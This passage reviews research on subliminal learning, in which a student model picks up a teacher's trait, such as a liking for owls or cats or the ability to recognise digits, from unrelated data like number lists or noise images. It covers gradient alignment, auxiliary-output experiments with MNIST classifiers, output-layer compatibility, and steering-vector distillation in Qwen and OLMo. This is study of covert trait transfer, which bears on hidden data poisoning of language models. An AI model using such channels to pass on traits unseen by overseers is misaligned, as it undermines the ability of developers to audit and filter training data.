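In practice, the student also takes many steps. After the first one, it is no longer at θ₀, so its sensitivities have changed and part of the gap has closed. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) point out that the theorem doesn't guarantee alignment at these later weights, although they found that alignment stayed weakly positive on most steps in a small classifier.

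Most researchers train with Adam or a similar optimizer, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight, so the proof no longer holds. Suppose the teacher's change is (1, 2) and the sensitivities are (3, −1). The gap is 3 − 2 = 1, so plain gradient descent moves the student along (3, −1), and the inner product with the teacher's change is 1. Adam's first step is about the same size for every weight, so it moves the student along (1, −1), and the inner product becomes −1. Researchers disagree about the optimizer's effect in language models. Blank and colleagues report that transfer needs an optimizer like Adam, while Tang and colleagues obtained it with plain gradient descent.

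The most awkward mismatch between the theorem and the experiments is that the best-known experiments give the teacher its love of owls through a system prompt, which leaves its weights unchanged. Δ is then zero, and the theorem's guarantee reduces to the trivial statement that an inner product with zero is zero. The *Nature* study also used teachers whose preferences came from fine-tuning, and these fit the theorem better. But the prompted teachers pass on their preferences too, so a full explanation has to cover them.

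One way to extend the argument is to treat the prompt as a small change to some other adjustable part of the model. In experiments of this form, Chen and colleagues kept the model's weights fixed and added a steering vector to its internal activity. The teacher's vector produced the trait, while the student's began at zero and was all that training could change. Both models therefore started from the same point, an ordinary model with a vector of zero, and the teacher's vector took the place of Δ. The derivation still works if the vector is small. It would take experiments to determine whether a system prompt acts like such a vector.

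## The test with a small image classifier

The *Nature* study also demonstrated subliminal transfer in a small image classifier. The trait is the ability to recognise handwritten digits, and the student acquires some of it by training on random noise, with no images of digits. Teacher and student start from the same random weights, and the teacher gets the trait from training instead of a system prompt. This makes the experiment much closer to the theorem's conditions than the number-list experiments.

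### Learning digits from noise

Kitkana and Arora repeated the demonstration with MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels, so the network takes in 784 numbers. These pass through two hidden layers of 256 units each to an output layer with 13 outputs. Ten of the outputs stand for the digits 0 to 9, and the network's answer is the digit with the highest score. The other three are auxiliary outputs, which don't stand for anything.

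The researchers gave the teacher and the student the same random starting weights. They trained the teacher on 50,000 labelled digits, with a loss that covered only the ten digit outputs. They then showed both networks 60,000 images of random noise and trained the student to match the teacher's three auxiliary outputs, with a loss that excluded the student's digit outputs.

Finally, each student used its digit outputs to classify 10,000 new images of digits. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time. Across 100 runs with different random seeds, the students averaged 55.28% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 10.48 percentage points and a range of 26.31% to 76.04%.

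The student can learn about digits in this way because all 13 outputs depend on the same hidden layers. Each output is a weighted sum of the activity in the second hidden layer. When the teacher trains on digits, the weights leading to its auxiliary outputs stay at their random starting values, since they have no effect on the digit loss. But the hidden layers change, so the auxiliary outputs change too.

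Suppose that one hidden unit responds both to sevens and to noise, with a weight of 0.3 to the output for seven and −0.2 to an auxiliary output. Training on sevens makes this unit more active in the teacher, because that raises the score for seven. If its activity rises by 1, the score for seven goes up by 0.3 and the auxiliary output goes down by 0.2. The student then has to lower its own auxiliary output by 0.2. Its weight from this unit to that output is also −0.2, so it can do this by raising the unit's activity by 1, which also raises its score for seven by 0.3.

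A student with different starting weights might have a weight of +0.2 to the auxiliary output. It would then lower that output by making the unit less active, which would also lower its score for seven. In the full network, hundreds of units change at once and the student has only three outputs to match, so it recovers only part of what the teacher learned.

In *zroe1's shortform*, the forum writer zroe1 suggests that each auxiliary output teaches the student roughly one new direction of activity in its last hidden layer. The student's digit outputs can make some use of these directions because their weights are the same ones the teacher started with. In zroe1's measurements, the number of directions that stood out from the untrained network roughly matched the number of auxiliary outputs. zroe1 describes this explanation as incomplete and speculative.

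Students trained on noise learned what their particular teacher had learned, not just a general ability to recognise digits. Madl tested this by training teachers on scrambled labels, for example calling each digit by the name of the next one. Their students gave the scrambled labels more often than chance would predict.

The noise and the auxiliary outputs also have no meaning, so the transfer can't depend on obscure associations like the one between owls and the number 121. This shows that a trait can transfer without such associations, though it doesn't rule them out in language models.

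### Small agreements over many steps

The theorem covers only the student's first step, but a student in this experiment takes about 290. Kitkana and Arora therefore measured whether imitating the teacher still helped the student recognise digits at later steps.

At each step they calculated two gradients at the student's current weights. The imitation gradient came from the loss on the auxiliary outputs, which the student was trained to reduce, and the trait gradient came from the loss on real digits, which the student never saw. If the two gradients have a positive inner product, a small step that improves the imitation also improves the student's digit recognition.

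The inner product was positive on 78% of steps, but the gradients were almost at right angles, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.0075. The network has about 270,000 weights, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about 0.002, positive or negative. The measured mean was several times larger than that.

Agreement this weak can still have a large effect over hundreds of steps, because the small improvements add up and much of the remaining movement has no consistent effect on digit recognition. The student's digit loss fell fastest early in training, when the agreement was strongest.

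This is only a correlation, so Kitkana and Arora also ran an experiment that removed the agreement. They subtracted the part of the imitation gradient that lay along the trait gradient whenever the two agreed. The remaining update was at right angles to the trait gradient, so it had no first-order effect on digit recognition. Average accuracy fell from 55.28% to 10.14%, about the same as guessing. The student still learned to imitate the auxiliary outputs just as quickly.

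The subtraction had little effect on the imitation because it removed only a tiny part of the update. The fraction of first-order progress lost is the square of the cosine, or about 0.006% at a cosine of 0.0075. The student can match the teacher's auxiliary outputs in many ways, and only a small part of its usual update teaches it about digits.

The experiment is strong evidence that the agreement between gradients causes the transfer, although the intervention did slightly more than remove the student's advantage. Kitkana and Arora subtracted the shared part only when the gradients agreed. They left the update alone when the gradients conflicted, so those steps could still make the student worse at recognising digits. This probably helps explain why the student's digit loss rose markedly during training. They also used the Adam optimizer, whose steps don't follow the gradient exactly, so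 the measured cosines are only a rough guide to how much each step helped.

These results extend the one-step argument to many steps, though only empirically. The theorem explains why the agreement exists at the start, and the experiment shows that enough of it remains in this network to produce the transfer.

Weakening the agreement for part of the training was much less effective than removing it. Kitkana and Arora tried liminal training, which Yanagisawa and colleagues had found to suppress transfer in small language models. It penalizes the student for moving away from the starting model's outputs, and the penalty fades to zero over the course of training. The penalty reduced the agreement during the first pass over the data, but the student caught up as the penalty faded and finished at 48.97%. Removing the agreement completely requires the trait gradient, which developers can calculate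 only if they know which trait to look for.

### The kernel account

Li and colleagues used a smaller classifier, with a single hidden layer of 100 units and 20 auxiliary outputs. Their teacher recognised 96.4% of digits. They then compared students that differed in their starting weights or in which weights could change during training.

| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Same start as the teacher, all weights free to change | 75.16% |
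| Same start, output layer frozen | 73.11% |
| Same start, hidden layer frozen | 8.37% |
| Same start, no training | 8.37% |
| Different start | 9.52% |

The student with the frozen output layer did almost as well as the one whose weights could all change, so nearly all of the transfer happens through the hidden layer. The result with the frozen hidden layer is less informative, because that student had to score the same as the untrained one. Only its weights to the auxiliary outputs could change, and they have no effect on the digit outputs.

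The student with different starting weights learned nothing useful. Kitkana and Arora's results show that accuracy can vary widely between seeds, but a gap between 75% and 10% is probably too large for that to explain. This student differed from the teacher in every layer, so the comparison can't show which layers need to match. Brockers and colleagues found that compatible output layers matter but closely matched hidden layers do not. DAIR.AI, which publishes summaries of AI papers, notes in *Subliminal Learning* that the *Nature* study itself includes transfer between digit classifiers with different starting weights.

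Li and colleagues explain their results with a kernel, which measures how much training a network on one input changes its output for another. In this case the two inputs are a noise image and a digit image. Let M be a table with a row for each digit output and a column for each auxiliary output. Each entry gives the strength of the connection between training that auxiliary output on the noise and changing that digit output on the digit. The connection works equally in both directions. If the teacher takes one small step on the digit image and the student then takes one on the noise image, the result is

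change in the student's digit logits ≈ η α M Mᵀ p

where α and η are the teacher's and student's learning rates. The list p is the push that the teacher's digit loss gives to the ten digit logits, up for the correct digit and down for the others.

The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. Mᵀp gives the change in the teacher's auxiliary outputs on the noise caused by its step on the digit image. The student then learns to match the changed outputs, and multiplying by M gives the effect on its own digit logits. The inner product of this effect with p is the squared length of Mᵀp times a positive number, so it can't be negative. As in the derivation with weights, this guarantee depends on the shared start.

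M depends on the weights to the digit outputs, the weights to the auxiliary outputs, and the overlap between the hidden layer's responses to the two images. The analysis therefore predicts that transfer will be poor if there are too few auxiliary outputs or if the student's training images have little overlap with digits.

Li and colleagues tested both predictions. The student's accuracy rose sharply as they increased the number of auxiliary outputs from one, then levelled off between five and ten. Even with many more, it reached only about 83%. The student also learned better from random noise than from real MNIST images, even though it later had to recognise real digits. Li and colleagues argue that noise varies in every direction and so affects more of the hidden layer, while images of digits resemble one another too much. The student learned little or nothing from a single constant image,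 which has no variety.

In real training the teacher takes many steps on many images, which adds two terms to the formula. One comes from drift. Both networks' sensitivities change as they train, so the table for the student's current step no longer matches the one for the teacher's earlier steps. The other comes from interference, because the teacher's steps on other digit images also change its auxiliary outputs. At any single step, these two terms can be larger than the one that helps the student.

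According to Li and colleagues, drift and interference act like random noise and average out over many steps, while the helpful term adds up. This would explain the weak but lasting agreement that Kitkana and Arora measured. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern over 1,500 steps of their own experiment, while the effect stayed close to zero for a student with a different initialization.

The analysis assumes without proof that the two terms average out. This is probably too simple for interference, since the teacher's steps on other sevens may well help the student recognise a particular seven. The analysis also assumes that the two networks' weights are close together, which is reasonable if the networks start from the same weights but not if they start from unrelated random ones.

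### Predicting how much a student will learn

Neither the theorem nor the kernel formula gives the student's final accuracy. Madl introduced a measure called coverage to predict it before the student trains. Coverage is the cosine between the student's first update and the teacher's total change, counting only hidden-layer weights. It is low when the training data distort the direction of the first update, as Chen and colleagues found in language models.

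Madl used the same kind of classifier as Kitkana and Arora and trained students on 54 kinds of noise, which differed in properties such as brightness and graininess. Coverage predicted which students would recognise digits best, with a rank correlation of about 0.95 (1 would mean the orders matched perfectly).

Simpler measures did much worse. The length of the first update correlated with accuracy at −0.36, partly because noise with high overall brightness produces long updates that teach the student little about digits. Improvement in the student's imitation of the auxiliary outputs also predicted accuracy poorly, with a correlation of −0.13. This fits Kitkana and Arora's finding that a student can imitate the teacher equally well with or without learning about digits.

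A stricter test used five new kinds of noise. Madl calculated the coverage for each and wrote down a predicted accuracy before training the students. The predictions were wrong by 5.9 percentage points on average. For one kind of noise, which changed rapidly from pixel to pixel, the accuracy predicted from coverage was 81.5%, and the students reached 82.5%. Madl had expected this noise to work badly because digits have smooth shapes. Madl's explanation for the result is that networks recognise digits partly by their edges, which also involve rapid changes between pixels.

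Madl also varied coverage directly by mixing two kinds of noise while keeping the overall strength of the images constant. As coverage rose from 0.012 to 0.042, accuracy rose from 12% to 54%. These cosines are small, like those Kitkana and Arora measured, but the differences between them correspond to large differences in what the student learns.

Coverage can therefore explain why students with the same starting weights as their teacher sometimes learn a lot and sometimes almost nothing. It is less reliable outside this simple network. In a small transformer, the type of network used for language models, its rank correlation with transfer was only 0.45.

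### One output layer for everything

A language model uses the same output layer to produce the logits for numbers and for animal names, with no auxiliary outputs. A trait might therefore transfer through the hidden layers, as in the classifier, or its transfer might depend on how the output layer relates different tokens. The classifier can't test the second possibility because its digit and auxiliary outputs have separate random weights.

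Li and colleagues argue that a language model's vocabulary plays the role of the auxiliary outputs. Its tens of thousands of tokens are more than enough to convey the state of the last hidden layer. However, their formula treats the outputs that the student copies as independent of the outputs that express the trait, whereas in a language model both come from the same layer.

In one experiment, a Qwen student was trained to match the last hidden layer of a Qwen teacher with a bias toward cats, at only a few of the layer's 3,584 positions, chosen at random. The student named the cat in 50% to 63% of its answers when it matched two to five positions and in about 6% when it matched one, compared with about 3% for a model without the bias. Matching a few arbitrary measurements of a teacher's internal activity can therefore transfer a preference between language models, much as matching a few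 auxiliary outputs can transfer digit recognition between small image classifiers. The teacher and student were both Qwen models, so this experiment can't show whether transfer requires a shared base model.

Other evidence suggests that the classifier and language models learn in different ways. Blank and colleagues trained a classifier in which only the biases could change. A bias is a constant added to a unit's activity regardless of the input, so changing the biases is similar to adding a steering vector. The student's accuracy stayed close to 10%. Blank and colleagues accept that their steering-vector explanation of transfer in language models doesn't cover the classifier.

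Two classifiers with different random weights share only their architecture when the experiment begins, whereas pretrained language models have already learned from similar text. This includes the models between which Tang and colleagues found transfer despite different starting weights. A failure of transfer between two random classifiers is therefore weak evidence that transfer between two pretrained language models must fail.

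Madl's experiments with language models support the same conclusion. Madl fine-tuned a teacher built on Pythia-410M to favour a particular word, then trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every token except that word. One student shared the teacher's base model and had a coverage of 0.29. Another, built on a separately trained version of Pythia, had a coverage of only 0.07 but acquired the preference at least as strongly. Madl attributes this to the output layer, because separately trained models relate words to one another in similar ways.

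To test this explanation, Madl gave a pretrained language model a set of random auxiliary outputs like the classifier's and trained students to match only those. In all 16 sets, the student with the teacher's base model acquired more of the teacher's preference for a certain word than the student with a different base model. Training on the same teacher's ordinary outputs passed the preference to both students. This suggests that transfer in the classifier depends so heavily on a shared start partly because the auxiliary outputs are random and separate. But the effect through the random outputs was small. The favoured word reached a probability of 0.048 in the student with the shared base model and 0.016 in the other, compared with more than 0.5 in both through the ordinary outputs.

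The number-list experiments don't fully match either result. Their students also learn from a language model's ordinary outputs. In Madl's experiment, such outputs readily transferred a preference to a separately trained model, but lists from a Qwen teacher taught OLMo almost nothing. Madl's two Pythia models share an architecture, a tokenizer and most of their training text, while Qwen and OLMo do not. Madl's students also had access to the teacher's full probabilities instead of only the tokens it wrote.

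## The case that matching output layers are enough

Brockers and colleagues tested which layers of two classifiers need to start with the same weights. They found that the hidden layers can start from unrelated random weights, or even have different architectures, as long as the output layers are compatible. If the same is true of language models, a shared base model may help mainly because it supplies a matching output layer.

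### Resetting one layer at a time

Brockers and colleagues used almost the same classifier as Kitkana and Arora but treated its output layer as two parts. The digit output layer contains the weights that turn the last hidden layer's activity into ten digit scores. The auxiliary output layer contains the weights for the auxiliary outputs, of which there are usually ten.

Before training each student on noise, the researchers gave one part of it new random weights and left the rest equal to the teacher's starting weights. The table shows the results across 20 random seeds.

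| Part of the student with new random weights | Effect on digit recognition |
|---|---|
| None | Accuracy rises with the number of auxiliary outputs and approaches the teacher's |
| First hidden layer, second hidden layer or both | Transfer is weaker but returns with enough auxiliary outputs |
| Auxiliary output layer | Transfer is much weaker |
| Digit output layer | Accuracy stays at chance with any number of auxiliary outputs |

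Transfer does not seem to need a shared start in every layer. Under the most favourable conditions, students whose two hidden layers had been reset to random values averaged 96.82% on digits, almost the same as their teachers' 96.86%. These students had 500 auxiliary outputs and trained on five million noise images. The researchers also froze the teacher's digit output layer and the student's auxiliary output layer, so that the output layers could not drift apart during training.

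In other experiments, the teacher and student shared only their output layers. Transfer still occurred when the student had one hidden layer more or fewer than the teacher. It also occurred when the student was a convolutional network with almost the same number of weights, although the researchers had to use smoother noise because such networks respond poorly to pixels that vary independently. The theorem about shared starting weights can't explain this result, since the hidden weights of the two networks don't correspond to each other.

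### How the student rebuilds the teacher's hidden activity

Let z be the activity of the last hidden layer for a given image, which in these networks is a list of 256 numbers. Each auxiliary output combines those numbers using fixed random weights, so it acts as a measurement of z along a random direction. If A is the table of auxiliary weights that both networks share, the student's training pushes it towards

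A z(student) = A z(teacher)

on every noise image.

An example with two hidden units shows why matching output layers can be enough. Suppose the teacher's hidden activity for some image is (2, 1). The first auxiliary output adds the two numbers, giving 3, and the second subtracts the second number from the first, giving 1. A student could match the first output with (2, 1), (3, 0) or (0, 3), but only (2, 1) matches both. A student that matches both outputs has therefore reproduced the teacher's activity, whatever weights its hidden layers started with. If the digit output layer uses the first number as the score for seven and the second as the score for one, the student scores seven higher than one, just as the teacher does.

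In the same example, the student can give the wrong answer if its output layer differs from the teacher's. Suppose the student's second auxiliary output subtracts the first number from the second instead. Only an activity of (1, 2) then produces 3 and 1, so the student matches the teacher's auxiliary outputs but its answer is "one". If the auxiliary outputs are computed the same way but the student's two digit scores are swapped, the student rebuilds (2, 1) and its answer is still "one".

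Ten auxiliary outputs measure only ten directions of the activity in 256 hidden units. Brockers and colleagues estimate that, with m auxiliary outputs and d hidden units, the part of the activity that identifies the correct digit shrinks to about m/d of its original strength, or about 4% for ten outputs and 20% for 50. The unmeasured part of the student's activity also adds noise. With 500 outputs, there are more measurements than hidden units, so they can determine the activity completely.

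Students that start with all of the teacher's initial weights need far fewer outputs; Kitkana and Arora's averaged 55% with only three. These students' hidden layers initially respond to training in the same way as the teacher's, so even a few outputs move them in a useful direction. On this view, sharing the hidden layers makes transfer much more efficient but is not essential.

The digit output layer is different because the student never trains it. Brockers and colleagues prove that a student with an unrelated random digit layer will, on average, score 10%, no better than guessing, even if it has copied the teacher's hidden activity perfectly. A random layer is equally likely to have its ten sets of weights in any order, so the highest score is equally likely to belong to any digit. Some individual students score above 20% by chance.

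The teacher trains its digit layer, so the student's untouched copy works only if that layer stays close to its starting point. Brockers and colleagues argue that it usually does. Early in training, the hidden activity for different digits is mixed together, so the digit weights have no consistent direction to move in. The hidden layers, however, get a clear push to separate the digits along the directions that the digit weights already define. When the digit weights later get a strong push, it mostly makes them longer without changing their direction.

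### Where transfer breaks down

The number of auxiliary outputs and the amount of noise data both limit transfer, and plenty of one doesn't make up for too little of the other. With a shared start and a single auxiliary output, accuracy rose to about 83% and then declined as the researchers added noise images. With only 1,000 noise images in each pass over the data, accuracy levelled off at about 29%, even with many auxiliary outputs.

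The student also has to reproduce the teacher's hidden activity on digits after seeing only noise. Students with a very narrow first hidden layer could not match the teacher's outputs well enough. Those with a very wide first hidden layer fitted the noise images they trained on but did not learn the general pattern. When the researchers made the task harder by using a larger collection of handwritten characters and more classes, the student's accuracy fell faster than the teacher's.

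The output layers don't have to match exactly. Brockers and colleagues added random noise to the student's auxiliary weights and derived a limit on how well its first update can then align with the teacher's change. On average, the alignment falls by a factor of at least

√(1 + r²)

where r is the length of the noise relative to the original weights. Noise half as long as the weights, for example, reduces the alignment by about 11%. The formula assumes fairly small noise, and in the experiments the second hidden layer lost alignment faster than it predicts. Adding more auxiliary outputs doesn't remove this error, because they are all distorted.

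Transfer can fail even when the teacher and student start with identical weights. When Brockers and colleagues made the last hidden layer very wide in both networks, the teacher remained accurate but the student's accuracy collapsed. The main cause was random drift in the student's auxiliary output layer during training, and freezing that layer made the decline much slower. They expect problems to begin above 1,000 hidden units, depending on the training. This limit can't apply unchanged to language models, since traits pass between copies of Qwen2.5-7B, whose last hidden layer has 3,584 units.

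### Why a different start ended transfer in another experiment

These results probably don't conflict with the experiment by Li and colleagues in which a student with a different start scored 9.52%. They write in their appendix that the teacher began "from a different initial state", which in their notation includes both output layers, and they don't mention keeping either one the same. The student therefore probably differed from the teacher in all its layers, while the students in the experiments by Brockers and colleagues differed only in some.

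If so, both explanations predict the same result. A student with an unrelated digit output layer should score about 10% on average, even if it has learned the teacher's hidden activity perfectly. This student probably couldn't learn that activity either. According to Brockers and colleagues, training can partly correct a mismatched auxiliary output layer, but only if the hidden layers start out the same.

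The experiment therefore can't show whether mismatched hidden layers or mismatched output layers prevented transfer, and it doesn't support the claim that a completely shared initialization is a "strict prerequisite". It is still a good guide to what happens when two classifiers start from independent random weights, because their output layers will differ too. Brockers and colleagues obtained transfer between networks with different hidden layers only by giving them the same output layers.

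The *Nature* study contains another exception to the need for a shared start. Brockers and colleagues report that a student with a different architecture acquired the trait, but only after the researchers had trained it to copy the teacher (behavioural cloning). This suggests that a student can become compatible with a teacher through training instead of inheriting its weights. Copying the teacher before it learned the trait would have supplied only compatibility, while copying it afterwards could also have passed on some of the trait directly. The summary by Brockers and colleagues doesn't specify which version the student copied, so it's unclear how strong this evidence is.

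### The output layer as a coordinate system

Chauhan and Shah (2026) reached a related conclusion in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, using a slightly larger classifier and three auxiliary outputs. They describe the shared output layer as a common coordinate system. Training on the auxiliary outputs aligns the student's hidden activity with the teacher's in these coordinates, and the digit outputs can then decode it.

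When Chauhan and Shah reset the student's whole output layer, its accuracy fell from 64.3% to 9.3%. Resetting only the auxiliary part left it at 38.0%, so much of the student's accuracy must have depended on the untouched digit weights. Brockers and colleagues report a more severe drop when only the auxiliary part is reset. The difference may be partly due to the number of auxiliary outputs. Chauhan and Shah used only three, and Brockers and colleagues found that adding auxiliary outputs at first made students with a reset auxiliary layer perform worse, which their theory does not explain.

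Freezing a layer has a different effect from resetting it. When Chauhan and Shah froze the weights between the image and the first hidden layer, accuracy fell from 42.3% to 15.2%. When they froze the output layer, it fell only to 38.2%, a difference small enough to be chance. The student therefore needs to be able to change its early weights, but they don't necessarily have to start out the same as the teacher's. The output layer has to match the teacher's but hardly needs to change. The resetting and freezing experiments used different sets of five seeds and had different baselines (64.3% and 42.3%), so small differences between them mean little.

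Chauhan and Shah also varied the teacher's learning rate. At a rate of 0.001, the teacher reached 96.2% accuracy and the student 49.9%. At 0.01, the teacher still reached 94.8%, but the student fell to 10.4%. The teacher's auxiliary outputs contained about 1.8 of a possible 3.3 bits of information about the digits, almost as much as those of a teacher whose students did learn, but the student could no longer use that information. Chauhan and Shah conclude that the teacher had moved too far from the shared start.

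Averaging the auxiliary outputs of several teachers also lowered accuracy, from 64.3% with one teacher to 34.8% with two and 19.8% with five, although the averaged outputs were just as informative about the digits. Each teacher had its own random start, including its own output layer, so the average did not measure any single teacher's hidden activity. Repeating this with teachers that have different hidden layers but the same output layer would test whether mismatched output layers are the problem. If they are, most of the transfer should remain.

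Chauhan and Shah ran the experiment that appears to show most directly that similar hidden activity matters. They gradually moved the teacher's starting weights away from the student's and measured how similarly the two networks represented the same digits, using CKA, a score on which 1 means the representations are equivalent. CKA fell along with the student's accuracy, with a correlation of 0.98. But they changed the output weights together with the hidden ones, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

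A comparison with their learning-rate experiment suggests that similar hidden activity is not enough. In that experiment, the student fell to chance while CKA was still 0.89. When the researchers varied the starting weights instead, more than half of the transfer remained at that level of CKA. Rotating the hidden activity leaves CKA unchanged but alters the output of a fixed digit layer. One possible explanation is that the teacher's hidden activity or digit weights had turned in a way that CKA can't detect and the student's digit layer couldn't adjust to.

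### What this predicts for language models

A language model has a single output layer, with a separate set of weights for every token. Brockers and colleagues suggest that the weights for tokens in the training data, such as numbers, act as the auxiliary output layer, and the weights for tokens that express the trait, such as animal names, act as the digit output layer. By learning to predict the teacher's numbers, the student would rebuild part of the teacher's hidden activity, and its weights for animal names would turn that activity into a preference for an animal.

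Unlike the theorem, this explanation also covers teachers whose preference comes from a system prompt, because the prompt changes the hidden activity that the student learns to reproduce.

Copies of one base model have the same output layer, so the explanation predicts that traits can pass between them. Two separately pretrained models have different output weights, but this doesn't rule out transfer. In the example with two hidden units, reversing the second auxiliary output made the student answer "one", and so did swapping the digit scores. With both changes, the student rebuilds (1, 2), uses the second number as the score for seven and correctly answers "seven". The two models' output weights can therefore differ, but the relation between the auxiliary and digit weights has to match.

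Models trained on similar text may well have similar relations between their number tokens and animal tokens. Brockers and colleagues cite evidence that this is often true within a model family, and predict that a teacher could therefore pass a trait to many models in its family. They leave open whether this extends to models with different tokenizers, which divide text into different sets of tokens.

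The evidence from language models is mixed. Madl's Pythia experiments fit the explanation, because a preference passed to a separately trained model much more easily through ordinary outputs than through random ones. Random outputs would not be expected to relate to each model's vocabulary in the same way. Blank and colleagues found no clear transfer between different sizes of Qwen2.5, which is harder to reconcile with the explanation because those models belong to one family. Their output layers may not have been similar enough, or the effect may have been too weak to detect.

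Tang and colleagues found that transfer is weak between Pythia models of different widths, as it is between models with different starting weights. They cite the classifier experiments as a possible explanation but did not measure how compatible the models' output layers were, so it is unclear whether pairs with more similar output layers show more transfer.

Even if traits do transfer between language models with similar output layers, it would be hard to identify the cause. Models with similar output layers have usually learned from similar text, so their hidden activity is probably similar too. Researchers also can't repeat the classifier experiment by resetting the hidden layers of a pretrained language model, because this would erase nearly everything it had learned.

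A better test would pretrain several small models on the same text, starting from different random hidden layers. Some would share an output layer, frozen throughout training, and the others would each have their own. If matching output layers are what matters, traits should pass much more easily between the models that share one.

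## The explanation from model-specific internal directions

A prompt such as "You love cats" leaves the teacher's weights unchanged but alters its internal activity as it writes. In June 2026, Blank and colleagues proposed that the prompt mainly shifts this activity in a single direction, and that a student trained on the teacher's numbers learns to shift its own activity in a similar direction. They call this steering vector distillation. In their account, the direction makes the model favour cats when someone asks about animals, and also slightly changes which numbers the model writes, in a way unrelated to cats. The effect on numbers differs between models, which would explain why transfer depends on a shared base model.

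### Measuring the two directions

As a language model processes text, it keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds its results to that list. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the token's list while the model runs. A suitable vector will make the model favour cats or talk like a pirate without any change to its weights or prompt.

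Blank and colleagues calculated two vectors for each trait, both averaged over many requests to continue a list of numbers:

teacher vector = average of (original model's activity with the cat prompt − its activity with a neutral prompt)

student vector = average of (student's activity − original model's activity), both with the neutral prompt

The teacher vector represents the average effect of the cat prompt, and the student vector represents the average effect of fine-tuning. The researchers usually measured both at the marker that starts the model's reply.

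The student's shift became steadily more similar to the teacher vector over the first 1,000 training steps. For a control student, the cosine similarity stayed at about 0.1. All the vectors come from requests for numbers, so some of the similarity might have nothing to do with the trait. But when the researchers subtracted the part shared by the vectors for all traits, the teacher and student vectors for the same trait were still very similar, while vectors for different traits were mostly close to perpendicular.

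In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt replaced the teacher's prompt with a steering vector, which they added only from a certain layer onwards. When they moved the starting layer, the layer where the shift in the student's activations best matched the vector moved too. When they subtracted the vector from the teacher's activations instead of adding it, the student's activations generally shifted the opposite way.

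### Removing and adding the directions

To test whether these directions cause the transfer, Blank and colleagues removed or added each one.

| Vector | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Remove it while the teacher writes its lists, leaving the cat prompt in place | Almost no transfer to students |
| Teacher | Add it to the original model, without the cat prompt, and train students on the resulting lists | Students acquire the trait |
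| Student | Restore the original model's activity along this direction | The student loses over half of the trait |
| Student | Add it to the original model, without any fine-tuning | The model shows the trait much more often |

The first result is the most convincing. The teacher still had the cat prompt, but removing the prompt's effect along this one direction stopped students trained on the teacher's lists from learning to like cats. The evidence about the student is weaker, because part of the trait remained after the third change. Blank and colleagues accept that a single vector doesn't explain everything the student learns.

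The experiments also included a teacher fine-tuned to prefer cats. Its students named the cat in 19.2% of their answers after nine passes over the data. Adding the student vector to the original model produced 58% of this preference, and removing it from the student eliminated over 80%. The explanation therefore seems to cover both kinds of teacher. It also held when the teachers wrote code or paraphrased ordinary text.

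A prompt probably does more than add one fixed vector, though. Morgulis and Hewitt froze a model and trained only a single vector so that the model would predict a teacher's numbers. When the teacher had been steered with a vector, the trained vector was very close to the original. The method failed in preliminary experiments with prompted teachers.

### The side effect on numbers

Steering vector distillation can work only if the cat direction affects the numbers a model writes. Blank and colleagues checked this by adding the teacher vector, at half strength, to the original Qwen as it predicted the cat-loving teacher's lists. The average loss per token fell from 0.727 to 0.682. Giving Qwen the cat prompt instead lowered the loss by 0.141, about three times as much. A student can therefore predict the lists better by shifting its activity in the cat direction.

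A student can learn a direction that has no meaning. When Blank and colleagues steered teachers with random vectors, the students' activity also shifted along those vectors, but the students acquired no recognisable trait. When the vector represented a trait, such as talking like a pirate, students trained on the number lists began to talk that way in ordinary conversation.

This suggests that a trait should transfer only if adding its vector directly to the model can produce the trait. Across 16 animals in Qwen, the strength of this steering effect correlated at 0.75 with the student's preference. Steering had no effect for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and none of these preferences transferred. The peacock vector had a strong effect, but the preference for peacocks transferred only after longer training.

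### Why another model might not learn the trait

Suppose a model's activity consists of only two values. Raising the first by 1 raises the score for "cat" by 1 when someone asks about animals. By an accident of training, it also raises the score for "7" by 0.5 when someone asks for numbers. Raising the second by 1 raises the score for "7" by 1 and has no effect on "cat".

A cat prompt shifts the teacher's activity by (1, 0), so the teacher writes 7 more often. Training a student built on the same model then raises the student's score for 7. The student's activity moves along (0.5, 1), the direction that raises this score fastest, and this also raises its score for "cat".

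Now suppose that in a second model, raising the first number also favours "cat" but lowers the score for 7 by 0.5. A student built on this model has to raise its score for 7 too, so training moves it along (−0.5, 1) and it ends up favouring "cat" less. Real models have thousands of directions and the lists contain hundreds of different numbers, so these chance effects would mostly cancel out and leave little transfer.

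Blank and colleagues, citing earlier research, say that transfer fails because models represent concepts differently. But this difference alone wouldn't prevent transfer. If the second model had all its concepts along different directions but the cat direction still favoured the same numbers, its student would learn to like cats. This is the same situation as in the network with reordered hidden units. Transfer depends on how the cat direction relates to the numbers. The output-layer explanation similarly requires the weights for number tokens and animal tokens to relate to each other in the same way in both models.

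Blank and colleagues tested the side effects directly with Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B. They calculated each model's vectors for ten traits (four animals and six emotions). They measured whether adding a model's vector helped it predict text from a teacher that had the same trait and was built on either Qwen or OLMo. For example, they gave OLMo the lists from a Qwen teacher with the cat trait and checked whether OLMo's own cat vector lowered its loss. If it did, training on those lists should push an OLMo student towards the cat trait.

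The vectors lowered the loss most reliably on text from the same model. OLMo's vectors raised OLMo's loss on numbers that Qwen generated, which fits the finding that OLMo students did not acquire preferences from Qwen teachers.

However, OLMo's vectors also had no effect on its loss for Qwen's ordinary text, where the trait was obvious. A vector that makes OLMo favour cats should help it predict text full of cats, whichever model wrote it. OLMo's vectors may therefore have worked badly for some other reason, such as having the wrong strength, which could also explain the result for numbers. Repeating the test with number lists from a Qwen model that had no cat prompt would help. If OLMo's cat vector raised the loss on those lists just as much, Qwen's preference for cats would not be the cause of the increase.

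A second comparison used OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Think, which share a base model but were trained differently afterwards. Each model's vectors lowered its loss on text from both models. On ordinary text, the Instruct model's vectors cut its loss by 61.3% for its own writing and 57.3% for the Think model's. The benefit across models was smaller for numbers but still present. The side effects therefore seem to survive at least some further training, so number lists should be able to pass a trait between these two models. Training one model on the other's lists would test this.

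### How this relates to the gradient argument

Li and colleagues distinguish research on what carries the hidden information from research on how training changes a model. The steering-vector explanation is mostly about the carrier, and the gradient argument is about training, so both can be right.

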